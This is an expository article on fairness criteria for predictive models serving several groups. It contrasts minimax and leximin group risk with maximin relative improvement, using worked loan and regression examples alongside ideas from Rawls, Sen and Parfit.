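# Leximin and relative-improvement criteria for fair learning across groups: what the worst-off group is guaranteed

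## What has to be compared when one model serves several groups?

Fair machine learning is the study of how well predictive models work for different groups of people, and of how to choose a model when the groups' interests conflict. A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past data. It uses facts about a person, such as age, income or a chest X-ray, to predict something unknown, such as whether they will repay a loan or whether they have pneumonia. Lenders and hospitals often use a single model for everybody. It is usually more accurate for some groups than for others, and adjusting it to suit one group can make it worse for another, so someone has to choose a compromise.

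Leximin and maximin relative improvement are two rules for making that decision. Under leximin, the designer does as well as possible by the worst-off group, then, without giving any of that up, by the next worst-off, and so on. Under maximin relative improvement, the designer first works out how much each group could gain over some reference model if the new model were built for that group alone. Any model the designer might choose gives each group some share of its possible gain, and the designer picks the model whose smallest share is largest.

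Both rules use the group risk R_g(f), which is the expected loss of model f on people from group g. A loss function scores a single prediction, and lower is better. For a yes-or-no prediction, the simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. With this loss, a risk of 0.28 means 28 mistakes per hundred people. For a quantity such as income, the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. A model's risk vector lists its risk for each group. The designer chooses from a set of models called the model class, F, which might contain every linear formula in age and years of schooling. Each model in F has one risk vector, so choosing a model amounts to choosing one of the available vectors.

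### Why one model forces a trade-off

Suppose that loan applicants with a certain income and credit history repay 90% of the time if they belong to group A and 60% of the time if they belong to group B. A model without group membership as an input must give all these applicants the same repayment probability, q. With squared loss, the avoidable part of the error is (q − 0.9)² for group A and (q − 0.6)² for group B. At q = 0.9, group A has no avoidable error and group B has 0.09. At q = 0.75, each has 0.0225. Between 0.6 and 0.9, moving q lowers one group's error and raises the other's, and collecting more data on income and credit history does not change this.

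Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) showed in *To Split or Not to Split* that whether this happens depends on how far the groups differ in the link between features and outcome, and how far their features overlap. The conflict is sharpest when the links differ and the features overlap, as with the loan applicants. For this case, they prove a lower bound on the loss that holds however much data the designer has and however rich the model class is. If the links agree, one model can suit both groups. If the features hardly overlap, a flexible enough model can learn one pattern where group A's members are and another where group B's are. A restricted model class can add conflicts of its own. For example, a straight line has the same slope for both groups, even when their features lie in different ranges.

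The obvious alternative to a shared model is to fit a separate model to each group. Wang and colleagues define the "benefit-of-splitting" as the worst group's loss under the best shared model, minus the worst group's loss when each group has its own best model. When the groups' distributions are fully known, this quantity is never negative, because a group's own best model is at least as good for that group as any shared one. There would therefore be very little left to decide if separate models were always available.

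### Why not one model per group?

Separate models for each group are often not available, because they require groups that do not overlap, as Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*. People belong to a race, a sex and an age band at once. A designer could split the population by every combination, but the groups quickly become small, since five racial categories, two sexes and six age bands already make sixty groups.

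A model fitted to a cell of a few dozen people will overfit, picking up accidental patterns that do not recur in the next sample. Wang and colleagues find that, when data are limited, splitting can harm the smaller group it was supposed to help. A shared model lets a small group benefit from the larger groups' data where the groups have patterns in common.

The law can also rule out giving each group its own model, because this requires knowing each person's group at the moment of prediction. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) names credit and insurance as fields where using protected attributes this way is illegal. In American lending, the restriction depends on the attribute. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, a creditor may not consider race, color, religion, national origin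 or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. A lender may, however, use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties and another for everyone older, though a lender who gives elderly applicants a narrow card of their own must make sure that it does not count their age against them.

In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*), stating that the underlying statute does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a neutral practice. The regulation still restricts the direct use of race or sex. It therefore gives lenders little guidance on choosing between two race-blind models whose errors fall on different people.

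European insurers lost a similar freedom earlier. A 2004 directive had let member states permit different premiums for men and women where sex was a determining factor in accurate actuarial data, according to *CJEU* (2011), the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's record of the Test-Achats case. The *Case Note Judgment of the European Court of Justice Grand Chamber* explains that in March 2011 the court held sex-specific premiums to be direct discrimination, even when good statistics supported them, and that unisex premiums became mandatory for contracts concluded from 21 December 2012.

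A single model is not required everywhere. Wang and colleagues note that in healthcare it can be both legal and ethical to use a sensitive attribute to improve predictions. A designer who chooses a single model still needs to know who belongs to which group in the training data to compute the group risks, even though the finished model does not take the group as an input.

### Baseline, regret and relative improvement

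A risk of 0.28 is hard to judge on its own, because it might be the best any model could do for the group or a serious failure. Two reference points help distinguish these cases.

One reference model is the baseline, f_0, against which the designer measures each group's gain or harm. It is often trivial, such as a model that predicts the overall average for everyone. The other is the group-optimal model, f_g*, which has the lowest risk for group g of any model in F, regardless of its risk for other groups. The group's available improvement is the difference between its risks under these two models, R_g(f_0) − R_g(f_g*). Its regret under a model f is its excess risk compared with its own optimum, R_g(f) − R_g(f_g*).

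Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, combine the two reference points into a single share, the relative improvement:

ρ_g(f) = (R_g(f_0) − R_g(f)) / Δ_g

where Δ_g stands for the group's available improvement, R_g(f_0) − R_g(f_g*). The top of the fraction is what the group gains over the baseline, and the bottom is the most it could have gained.

A group with a baseline risk of 0.40 and a best achievable risk of 0.20 has an available improvement of 0.20. If the designer chooses a model that gives the group a risk of 0.28, the group gains 0.12 over the baseline, so its relative improvement is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%. Its regret is 0.08, the other 40% of the available improvement. Relative improvement always equals one minus the ratio of regret to available improvement.

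The share is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the group optimum. It cannot exceed 1 for any model in the class, but it can fall below 0. If the chosen model had given this group a risk of 0.46, the group's share would have been −30%, and the group would have been better off with the baseline. The share also requires a positive denominator, so it is undefined for a group if no model in F beats the baseline.

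The guaranteed share, ρ*, is the largest value that the smallest share of any group can take across all models in F. If F contains the baseline, ρ* is never negative. This gives the no-harm guarantee that, under a model that attains ρ*, every group's risk is at most its risk under the baseline.

### Pareto optimality and the leximin ordering

Suppose that three models are on offer for groups A, B and C, with these risk vectors:

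- f_1: (0.30, 0.25, 0.10)
- f_2: (0.30, 0.25, 0.20)
- f_3: (0.15, 0.30, 0.22)

There is no reason to choose f_2, because f_1 gives groups A and B the same risk and halves group C's. A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model lowers one group's risk without raising another's. f_2 fails this test, while f_1 and f_3 pass it because switching from either to the other raises some group's risk. A model is weakly Pareto optimal if no other available model lowers every group's risk. f_2 meets this weaker standard, and f_1 does not rule it out because the two models tie for groups A and B.

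The difference between the two standards matters for any rule that looks only at the worst-off group. The minimax rule, which minimises the largest risk, cannot separate these three models because the largest risk is 0.30 in each. A designer who used only this rule might pick f_2 by accident.

Leximin sorts each vector from the largest risk to the smallest and compares the sorted lists entry by entry, stopping at the first difference. The sorted list for f_1 is 0.30, 0.25, 0.10; for f_2 it is 0.30, 0.25, 0.20; and for f_3 it is 0.30, 0.22, 0.15. The first entries tie. At the second entry, 0.22 is lower than 0.25, so leximin ranks f_3 first without comparing the third entries, even though f_1 has a lower simple average across the three groups. The comparison also ignores which group has which risk, so the first entries tie even though group A has the highest risk under f_1 and group B has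 the highest under f_3.

A large gain lower down the list never makes up for even a tiny loss at the top. A fourth model that gave every group a risk of 0.299 would beat f_3, because 0.299 is below 0.30, even though group A's risk would nearly double.

The term "leximin" comes from settings where the numbers are benefits, so the smallest one belongs to the worst-off party. When the numbers are risks, leximin compares the largest first. Diana and colleagues call this lexicographic minimax fairness and define it in steps. The first step minimizes the highest group risk and keeps only the models that reach that minimum. The second step minimizes the second-highest risk among those models, and so on. For relative improvements, leximin starts from the smallest share, and the rule that stops after this first step is called maximin. This concern for the worst-off is often associated with the philosopher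 John Rawls.

### Three ways to be worst off

So far, "worst-off" has meant "highest risk". Given a baseline and a group optimum, it could mean at least two other things. Group B in the table below is the group from the worked example.

| Group | Baseline risk | Best achievable risk | Risk under chosen model | Regret | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 80% |
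| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 60% |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 20% |

Group A has the highest risk, group B has the largest regret, and group C has received the smallest share of its available improvement. A designer who wants to help the worst-off group could reasonably start with any of them.

The case for putting group A first is that its members live with the most errors, whatever the cause. But the designer can remove hardly any of those errors, since no model in the class gets group A's error below 0.40. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a very small example to show how badly minimising the highest risk can go. One group's outcome is always 0.1, and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The designer must choose between two constant guesses, 0.3 and 0.6, scored by squared loss. The guess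 of 0.3 gives the groups risks of 0.04 and 0.29, and the guess of 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26, so minimising the highest risk selects 0.6. Compared with 0.3, that choice lowers the coin-flip group's risk by 0.03 and raises the predictable group's by 0.21. The predictable group then has all the regret, while the coin-flip group still has the highest risk, although 0.25 of its 0.26 is noise that no constant guess could remove.

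Subtracting each group's best achievable risk removes the part of the risk due to noise. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups*, contrast their regret criterion on this point with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), an established method that minimises the worst group's risk without this subtraction. They subtract the Bayes risk, which is the lowest risk any rule could reach. Regret is defined here as in Agarwal and Zhang, who subtract the lowest risk within the model class.

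Regret is still measured in the raw units of the loss. By that measure group B is twice as badly served as group C, even though group C has lost four-fifths of everything it stood to gain. Han and colleagues found a real case in 2018 US census survey data, when they used age alone to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. The available improvement was about ten times larger for non-white workers. The model with the smallest worst-case regret gave non-white workers 82% of their available improvement and white workers −74%, meaning its predictions for white workers were worse than a flat average. The model that maximised the smallest share of available improvement gave both groups 57%.

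Shares also have a weakness, because they give a small change in risk a lot of weight when a group has little available improvement. Group C's available improvement is only 0.05, so lowering its risk by 0.01 raises its share by 20 percentage points, while the same reduction raises group B's share by 5 points. If the two groups are the same size and the loss counts mistakes, a designer who compares shares gives one mistake in group C as much weight as four in group B.

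## What does protecting the group with the highest risk guarantee?

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Its difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls meant the principle for choosing between economic systems in a society that already secures equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. The principle covers income, wealth and positions of power, so applying it to prediction errors extends it.

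Economists had already turned the idea into a general way of ranking outcomes when Sen (1979), in the lecture *Equality of What?*, set out leximin for people's levels of utility. Sen notes that Rawls did not measure advantage by utility. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, add that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefit of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst off. Fair learning is closer to Rawls on this point, because a group's risk is an average over its members. That average can fall while some members get worse predictions, so nothing in this section is a guarantee to an individual.

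*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) applied the idea to classifiers by looking for the Pareto optimal classifier with the smallest maximum group risk. Diana and colleagues followed with algorithms for the minimax rule and then for the leximin version. The minimax rule is still used, for example in *M²FGB* (2025), which trains ensembles of decision trees.

### The definition, level by level

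Let R_(j)(f) be the j-th highest group risk under model f, so that R_(1)(f) is the largest. With m groups, Diana and colleagues define lexicographic minimax fairness by narrowing the model class m times. Let F_0 be the whole class F. Then, for j = 1, 2, …, m:

γ_j = the minimum of R_(j)(f) over all models f in F_(j−1)

F_j = the models f in F_(j−1) for which R_(j)(f) = γ_j

The models in F_1, whose highest group risk is γ_1, are the minimax models. The models left in F_m are the leximin models.

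All three models compared in the previous section reach γ_1, which is 0.30. Only f_3 reaches γ_2, which is 0.22, and γ_3 is then 0.15.

A designer could break the tie at the first level differently. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana and colleagues choose the minimax model with the lowest overall error, which would be f_1 if the three groups were the same size. Martinez and colleagues' condition rules out f_2 but leaves both f_1 and f_3. The argument for leximin is that a designer who cares about the worst-off has no reason to stop caring once one group's risk is settled. Leximin is difficult to apply in practice, however, because a tiny error in estimating γ_1 can greatly change the later levels.

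### The exact guarantee

Let f* be a minimax model and f_0 any reference classifier in F. For every group g,

R_g(f*) ≤ γ_1 ≤ max_h R_h(f_0)

where the maximum on the right runs over all groups h. The first inequality holds because γ_1 is the highest group risk under f*. The second holds because no model in F has a lower maximum than γ_1. So every group's risk under f* is at most the largest group risk under the reference classifier. Leximin models have the same guarantee, since they are all minimax models.

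The group with the highest risk under f_0 gets a no-harm guarantee. Its risk cannot be higher under f*, because the ceiling is its own current risk. For every other group, the ceiling is the highest-risk group's current risk. If the baseline's risk vector is (0.10, 0.40), the guarantee caps both groups at 0.40, which is four times the first group's current risk.

The guarantee holds only if the reference classifier belongs to F. A lender who replaces a complicated old model with a simple linear formula doesn't have it, because the old model may lie outside F and have a lower maximum risk than any classifier in F.

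The guarantee also covers only the kind of error that the designer has chosen to measure, so a useless classifier can satisfy it. Diana and colleagues point out that a classifier that always predicts "negative" has a false positive rate of zero in every group, which makes it a minimax solution for false positives. To control false positives, they instead minimise overall error subject to a cap on each group's false positive rate.

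### Equal error rates and levelling down

A more common approach to group fairness requires every group to have the same error rate. The minimax rule does at least as well for every group. Suppose that a model in F gives every group the same risk, e. Its largest group risk is then e, so by the guarantee above, every group's risk under a minimax model is at most e. Martinez and colleagues prove this, as do Diana and colleagues.

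The loan applicants from the previous section show how large the difference can be. The model gives everyone the same repayment probability, q, although 90% of group A and 60% of group B repay. Each group's full risk is the sum of its avoidable error, which is (q − 0.9)² for group A and (q − 0.6)² for group B, and noise that no choice of q removes, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for group A and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for group B.

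| q | Group A's risk | Group B's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.1125 | 0.2625 |
| 0.65 | 0.1525 | 0.2425 |
| 0.60 (minimax) | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 (equal risks) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two risks are equal only when q is 0.5, which understates the repayment rate of both groups and leaves both worse off than the minimax choice does.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the philosophical term "levelling down" for cases where a system becomes "fair" because every group does worse, or because the better-served groups sink to the level of the worst-served. They object to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group. In cancer screening, for instance, lowering the detection rate for one group to match another's means missing more cancers. They blame the habit of measuring fairness only as a gap between groups, since making the better-served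 group worse off closes the gap just as well as helping the worse-served group.

Diana and colleagues make a similar point about software that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families involved are disadvantaged, so raising the error for some of them cannot be justified as redistribution from rich to poor.

An experiment by Martinez and colleagues shows levelling down on hospital data. They predicted whether intensive-care patients would die, and split the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they did die. A model trained for average performance was right for 89.5% of patients overall but for only 19.0% in the worst-served group. Their minimax classifier raised accuracy in the worst-served group to 72.6%, though overall accuracy fell to 76.2%. They then adjusted the minimax classifier's outputs to equalise accuracy across the groups. This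 narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 17.1 to 11.4 percentage points, but it didn't help the worst-served group, where accuracy fell slightly to 72.0%. Average accuracy across the groups fell from 78.3% to 72.3%.

Some people think equality is worth having even when it makes some people worse off and no one better off. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, the philosopher Derek Parfit accepts that it is not absurd to call an outcome in one way better because everyone is equally badly off, and he calls the levelling down objection forceful but not decisive. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in the decisions for which people now use machine learning. They would rather set a minimum acceptable rate for each group, such as a detection rate that no group may fall below. A minimax designer raises that minimum as far as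 the model class allows instead of choosing it in advance.

The one-line proof applies only when the equal-error model belongs to F and both rules use the same measure of error. For example, a hospital that equalises the rate of missed diagnoses across groups may well have a lower rate in some groups than one that minimises the highest overall error of any group.

### Groups that can lose

Suppose the baseline has risks (0.10, 0.40) and the only alternative has risks (0.30, 0.35). Leximin selects the alternative, because 0.35 is below 0.40. If risk is the error rate, the alternative makes five fewer mistakes per hundred people in the second group and twenty more per hundred in the first, whose risk triples. Both models are Pareto optimal, and choosing the alternative isn't levelling down, because the second group gains.

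With more groups, the exchange can be far more lopsided. Leximin ranks the error rates (0.49, 0.49, 0.49) above (0.50, 0, 0). Choosing the first over the second spares one group one mistake per hundred people but raises the error rate of each of the other two groups from zero to 49%.

Sen criticises leximin for ignoring both how much each side stands to gain or lose and how many people lose. For example, it ranks a pair of utilities (3, 2) above (10, 1) just as firmly as above (4, 1). Sen also reports a theorem showing that leximin cannot be kept only for conflicts between two parties, when everyone else is unaffected, while numbers count in other conflicts. If the ranking must cover every possible list of utilities, and must compare two lists without looking at any others, then leximin for two parties implies leximin for any number.

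The three-group example shows why. The move from (0.50, 0, 0) to (0.49, 0.49, 0.49) can be made in two steps, passing through (0.495, 0.49, 0). The first step affects only the first two groups, and the second affects only the first and third. In both steps, the first group is the worse off of the two and gains, so the two-party rule approves. Anyone who accepts both steps has accepted the whole move. Rejecting it requires letting the size of the gains and losses matter even when only two groups are involved.

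Leximin also protects whichever group has the highest risk, not a particular group. From the same baseline of (0.10, 0.40), it would accept a model with risks (0.39, 0.01). The first group goes from best served to worst served, but the highest risk still falls. Sen makes this point about leximin in general, and Rawls's principle works the same way. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Least-advantaged position*, explain that Rawls identifies the least advantaged as whoever occupies the lowest place in the distribution. So a regulator who hears that a lender "protects the worst-off group" can't conclude that older applicants, for example, are no worse off than before. That follows only if older applicants had the highest risk under the old model and the old model was in the class.

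### The case for such strong priority

Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* separates two reasons for favouring the worse off. One is to make people more equal. The other is to give priority to those who are worse off, whether or not this makes people more equal. On the second view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This explains what is wrong with levelling down, which benefits nobody, and why a smaller gain for the worst-served group, such as five fewer mistakes, can outweigh a larger loss elsewhere, such as twenty more.

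The priority view supports giving extra weight to the worse-off group's mistakes, but it alone gives no reason to make that weight unlimited, as leximin does. Someone who holds the view could give the second group's mistakes three times the weight of the first group's. The five mistakes prevented would then count as fifteen, still fewer than twenty, and the baseline would win. The alternative wins only if the weight is above four, or above 98 in the three-group example.

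Rawls has a different argument, based on reciprocity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that under the difference principle, the better-off never gain at the expense of the worse-off. A designer who keeps the baseline asks the second group, which already has the most mistakes, to accept five more per hundred so that the first group can have fewer. The first group can also object to the alternative, and its loss is bigger, but it would still be better served than the second group.

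The same article explains that Rawls did not think caution about ending up worst-off was enough to justify the difference principle. Such caution makes sense when every other option has an outcome that people could not accept, but it is a weaker argument against a system that already guarantees everyone a decent minimum. The same seems true of predictions. If a risk of 0.40 means that a hospital misses treatable disease, there is a strong case for lowering it almost regardless of the harm to other groups. If 0.40 and 0.35 are both tolerable, it is hard to see why the small difference between them should take priority over every effect on other groups, and a minimum standard like the one Mittelstadt and colleagues propose looks more sensible.

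The group with the highest risk may also not be disadvantaged. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, Martinez and colleagues found that an ordinary logistic regression was right for 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men. By this measure men are the worst-off group, so the minimax rule gives them priority. This made little difference in that experiment, where the minimax version was right for 91.9% of women and 81.0% of men, changes about as large as the variation between runs. But it would be odd to justify giving men priority by citing Rawls, whose least advantaged are people with low incomes and poor prospects. Even where the group with the highest risk is also the least advantaged, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that applying Rawls's difference principle to one local decision at a time is not enough to make a society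 fair.

### When a hard-to-predict group sets the model

A group can have the highest risk simply because its outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose that group h still has the highest risk under its own group-optimal model, f_h*. No model in F gives group h a lower risk than f_h* does, so γ_1 equals R_h(f_h*), and only models that are optimal for group h remain after the first step. Leximin can then help the other groups only if several models are optimal for group h. If f_h* is the only one, leximin selects it no matter how much another model would lower the other groups' risks.

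This happened to the loan applicants. At q = 0.6, group B has the lowest risk it can have, 0.24, which is still above group A's 0.18. So the minimax model is the one the lender would have built for group B alone, and it assigns a 60% repayment probability to people in group A, who repay 90% of the time. Raising q to 0.65 would lower group A's risk by 0.0275 and raise group B's by 0.0025. Leximin rules this out, although group A would gain eleven times what group B would lose.

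Sen describes a similar problem when leximin is applied to utilities, because it directs more income to people who are hard to please and have to be "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" to reach an ordinary level of contentment. Rawls avoids this by measuring goods instead of utility and by holding people responsible for their own tastes. Sen replies that this also ignores people who need more through no choice of their own, such as those with a disability. A hard-to-predict group may resemble the people who are hard to please or those with a disability, depending on why it is hard to predict.

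Sometimes the outcomes really are close to random, and the group has a weak claim to determine the choice of model. Agarwal and Zhang object to minimising the highest risk for this reason, though they also construct a case in which it arguably picks the better model. At other times the designer has collected the wrong information. A lender that records salaries but not irregular earnings will find self-employed applicants hard to predict, and their high risk results from the lender's choice of data. Martinez and colleagues note that better input features can reduce differences in risk that no choice of classifier could eliminate without unnecessary harm. Looking at raw risks has the advantage of exposing this kind of failure, whereas subtracting the best risk achievable with the existing features would hide it. But the minimax rule can't fix the failure. The self-employed applicants need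 the lender to collect better data, and until it does, giving them priority may harm the other applicants a good deal while helping the self-employed very little.

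## What does maximin relative improvement guarantee each group?

Under the minimax rule, a group whose outcomes are hard to predict can determine the model for every group. Maximin relative improvement avoids this by comparing shares of available improvement instead of risks. A hard-to-predict group may have the highest risk under every model in the class and still receive 100% of the improvement available to it, in which case the criterion gives no reason to choose a different model for that group's sake.

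Let f_RI be the model that this rule selects. Its smallest share is the guaranteed share, ρ*.

### Why no group does worse than the baseline

Han and colleagues prove the no-harm guarantee assuming that the model class F contains the baseline and that some improvement is available for every group.

1. Under the baseline, every group gains R_g(f_0) − R_g(f_0) = 0, so every group's share is 0.
2. The smallest share under the baseline is therefore 0 as well.
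3. The designer could have chosen the baseline, so the best attainable smallest share, ρ*, is at least 0.
4. Every group's share under f_RI is at least ρ*, so no share is negative. Since the available improvement is positive, this means that R_g(f_RI) ≤ R_g(f_0) for every group.

The argument works for any loss function and any number of groups, even if they overlap. It assumes that the designer knows the true group risks rather than estimating them from a sample.

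The previous section had a baseline with risks (0.10, 0.40) and an alternative with risks (0.30, 0.35). Suppose the designer also has a third model, with risks (0.08, 0.38). Group A's available improvement is then 0.02 and group B's is 0.05.

| Model | Group A's risk | Group B's risk | Group A's share | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |
| Alternative | 0.30 | 0.35 | −1,000% | 100% |
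| Third model | 0.08 | 0.38 | 100% | 40% |

A minimax designer still picks the alternative. A designer who maximises the smallest share picks the third model, which helps both groups but leaves Group B with a risk of 0.38 when it could have been 0.35. Maximin relative improvement ensures that no group does worse than the baseline, but it may not minimise the highest group risk.

The no-harm guarantee alone is a weak reason to prefer this rule. A designer who minimised the highest risk, subject to the constraint that no group does worse than the baseline, would also choose the third model here. Han and colleagues point out that other fair learning methods typically need such a constraint added, while their objective provides the protection without one. That is convenient, but the guarantee that applies when ρ* is above zero is more distinctive.

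### A limit on each group's risk

Han and colleagues state their guarantee as a share: every group receives at least ρ* of its available improvement. The following rearrangement, worked here from their definition, turns it into a limit on risk. Since ρ_g(f_RI) is at least ρ*, multiplying both sides by the available improvement gives

R_g(f_0) − R_g(f_RI) ≥ ρ* × (R_g(f_0) − R_g(f_g*))

and moving the terms around gives

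R_g(f_RI) ≤ (1 − ρ*) R_g(f_0) + ρ* R_g(f_g*)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the group's baseline risk and its best achievable risk. It equals the baseline risk when ρ* is 0, and when ρ* is 1, every group gets the risk of its own best model.

Take the three groups from the first section's table again, and suppose that the model class allows a guaranteed share of 60%.

| Group | Baseline risk | Best achievable risk | Highest possible risk under f_RI |
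|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Maximin relative improvement gives each group its own upper limit on risk. The minimax rule sets one limit for all groups, which would guarantee group C very little because group A's risk can't go below 0.40. A group whose share is exactly ρ* has risk equal to its limit, and the other groups have risk below theirs. The same inequality caps each group's regret at 1 − ρ* of its available improvement.

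No model in F can give every group a relative improvement greater than ρ*, because ρ* is by definition the most that the worst-served group can get. An individual group might still do much better under another model that makes some other group worse off.

For squared loss, the share can be expressed using the more familiar R², the fraction of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. Han and colleagues show that when the baseline predicts the average outcome, and this average is correct for each group, a group's share equals the R² of the chosen model divided by the R² of the group's own best model. If a group's own best model explains 30% of the variation in its members' incomes, a guaranteed share of 60% means that the shared model explains at least 18%.

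A group can get a large share of its possible improvement and still gain little if that possible improvement is small. For example, if no model can explain more than 1% of the variation in a group's incomes, even a share of 100% leaves its members with predictions barely better than the group's average income.

### How large is the guaranteed share?

Nothing so far rules out a ρ* of 1% or 0%, so the value of the guarantee depends on how much the groups' best models differ. A regression with one feature shows this relationship exactly. We work it out here, starting from Han and colleagues' formula for linear regression.

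Let the feature x have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The outcome is ax plus noise in group A and bx plus noise in group B, where the noise has mean 0 at every value of x. The model class contains every line θx, the loss is squared error, and the baseline predicts 0 for everyone.

For a person in group A, the prediction misses by (a − θ)x plus the noise. Squaring this and averaging over the group gives

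R_A(θ) = (θ − a)² + σ_A²

where σ_A² is the variance of the noise. The baseline, θ = 0, has risk a² + σ_A². The group-optimal line, θ = a, has risk σ_A². The available improvement is therefore a², and group A's share is

ρ_A(θ) = 1 − (θ − a)² / a²

The formula no longer includes the noise, so a group does not gain or lose priority by having unpredictable outcomes. Group B's share has the same form, with b in place of a.

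Suppose both slopes are positive and a is the larger. Maximising the smaller share then means minimising the larger of two relative errors, (a − θ)/a and (θ − b)/b. Cook (2018), in *minimizing relative error*, presents the same problem as a guessing game. Someone knows that a number lies between 30 and 42 and wants the guess with the smallest worst-case error relative to the true value. The midpoint, 36, is off by a fifth if the true value is 30, whereas 35 is off by at most a sixth. The best guess is the harmonic mean of the two ends, here 35, which is lower than the midpoint because the same miss is proportionally larger for a smaller number.

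In the regression, raising θ reduces group A's relative error and increases group B's, so the best θ makes them equal:

(a − θ)/a = (θ − b)/b, which gives θ = 2ab/(a + b)

Both relative errors are then (a − b)/(a + b), and the guaranteed share is

ρ* = 1 − ((a − b)/(a + b))² = 4ab/(a + b)²

If group A's slope is 1 and group B's is 0.25, the solution is θ = 0.4, which is 60% below group A's slope and 60% above group B's. Since 0.6² is 0.36, each group loses 36% of its available improvement and keeps 64%. Minimising the largest regret would instead give the midpoint, 0.625, and leave group B worse off than the baseline. Han and colleagues use slopes of 2 and 7 in their illustration and report 69% for both groups, which agrees with the formula.

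The guaranteed share depends only on the ratio between the slopes:

| Larger slope divided by smaller slope | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5.8 | 50% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 4% |

Moderate disagreement between the groups' slopes does little harm. When one slope is twice the other, the best compromise is off by a third for each group, but under squared loss that error becomes a loss of only a ninth.

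The two groups get equal shares here, and Han and colleagues prove that any two groups do if the loss is convex and some technical conditions hold. As the model moves from one group's optimum to the other's along the best available compromises, the first group's share falls from 100% and the second's rises to 100%, so they must be equal at some point. With three or more groups, the shares can differ. The line θ = 0.4 would give 96% to a third group with a slope of 0.5, and 100% to one with a slope of 0.4.

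Adding groups whose slopes lie between the smallest and the largest doesn't lower the guaranteed share, because their relative error at the solution is no bigger than that of the groups with the smallest and largest slopes. Twenty groups with slopes between 0.25 and 1 are still guaranteed 64% each. In this example, the guarantee therefore depends on the spread of the slopes rather than the number of groups.

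The same formula applies to the loan applicants, whose groups have repayment rates of 90% and 60%. If the baseline assigns everyone a repayment probability of q = 0.5, the groups' best values lie 0.4 and 0.1 above it. The ratio is again four to one, so the guaranteed share is 64% and the solution is q = 0.66. Group A's risk is then 0.1476 and group B's is 0.2436, compared with 0.18 and 0.24 under the minimax choice, q = 0.6. Moving from the minimax choice to this solution reduces group A's risk by nine times as much as it increases group B's.

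### When one group's gain is another's loss

If the slopes are 1 and −1, group A gains over the baseline only when θ is between 0 and 2, and group B gains only when θ is between −2 and 0. No line helps both, so ρ* is 0 and the designer has to keep the baseline. The criterion then guarantees each group only that it will do no worse than the baseline.

The same happens for any two slopes with opposite signs, however unequal they are, and it takes only one group whose slope has the opposite sign from the rest. Suppose that nineteen groups have a slope of 1 and a twentieth has a slope of −0.1. Maximin relative improvement rules out a line with θ = 0.1 because it would raise the twentieth group's risk by 0.03, even though it would lower the risk of each of the other nineteen by 0.19.

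The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a bargaining rule that gives each party the same share of its greatest possible gain. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) objects that this rule keeps everyone's gain small when one party's gain requires large sacrifices from the others. In the extreme case, one party cannot gain at all unless the others gain nothing, so everyone stays at the default. The maximin version is slightly more flexible because it doesn't require equal shares. If the twentieth group could stay at 0% while the other nineteen gained, the designer would be free to choose a model that helped the nineteen. But the objection applies in full when the nineteen groups' gain means even a small loss for the twentieth.

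Whether that is a serious fault depends on the baseline. If the twentieth group already relies on the baseline model for its medical diagnoses, it has a good reason to resist a change that would make those diagnoses worse. Its complaint is weaker if the baseline is a flat average that nobody has used. For the loan applicants, moving the baseline from 0.5 to 0.75 puts it between the two groups' repayment rates. Group A then wants a higher q and group B a lower one, so the guaranteed share drops from 64% to zero.

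Having more features can make a compromise easier. Suppose that two groups have the same distribution of features, equal available improvements under squared loss, and an unrestricted linear model with a baseline of 0. Let r be the correlation between the predictions of the two groups' own best models. The best compromise is the average of those two models, and the guaranteed share works out as

ρ* = (1 + r)/2

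This follows from treating the groups' best models as two points. A group's regret is the squared distance between its best model and the chosen one, so the halfway point minimises the larger regret. If the groups' best predictions always agree, r is 1 and each group gets all the improvement its own best model would give. If they are exact opposites, r is −1 and neither group gets any improvement. If schooling alone predicts income in one group, age alone predicts it equally well in the other, and schooling and age are uncorrelated, r is 0. A model that gives half weight to each feature then secures 50% of the possible improvement for both groups.

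### When each of m groups is sure of 1/m

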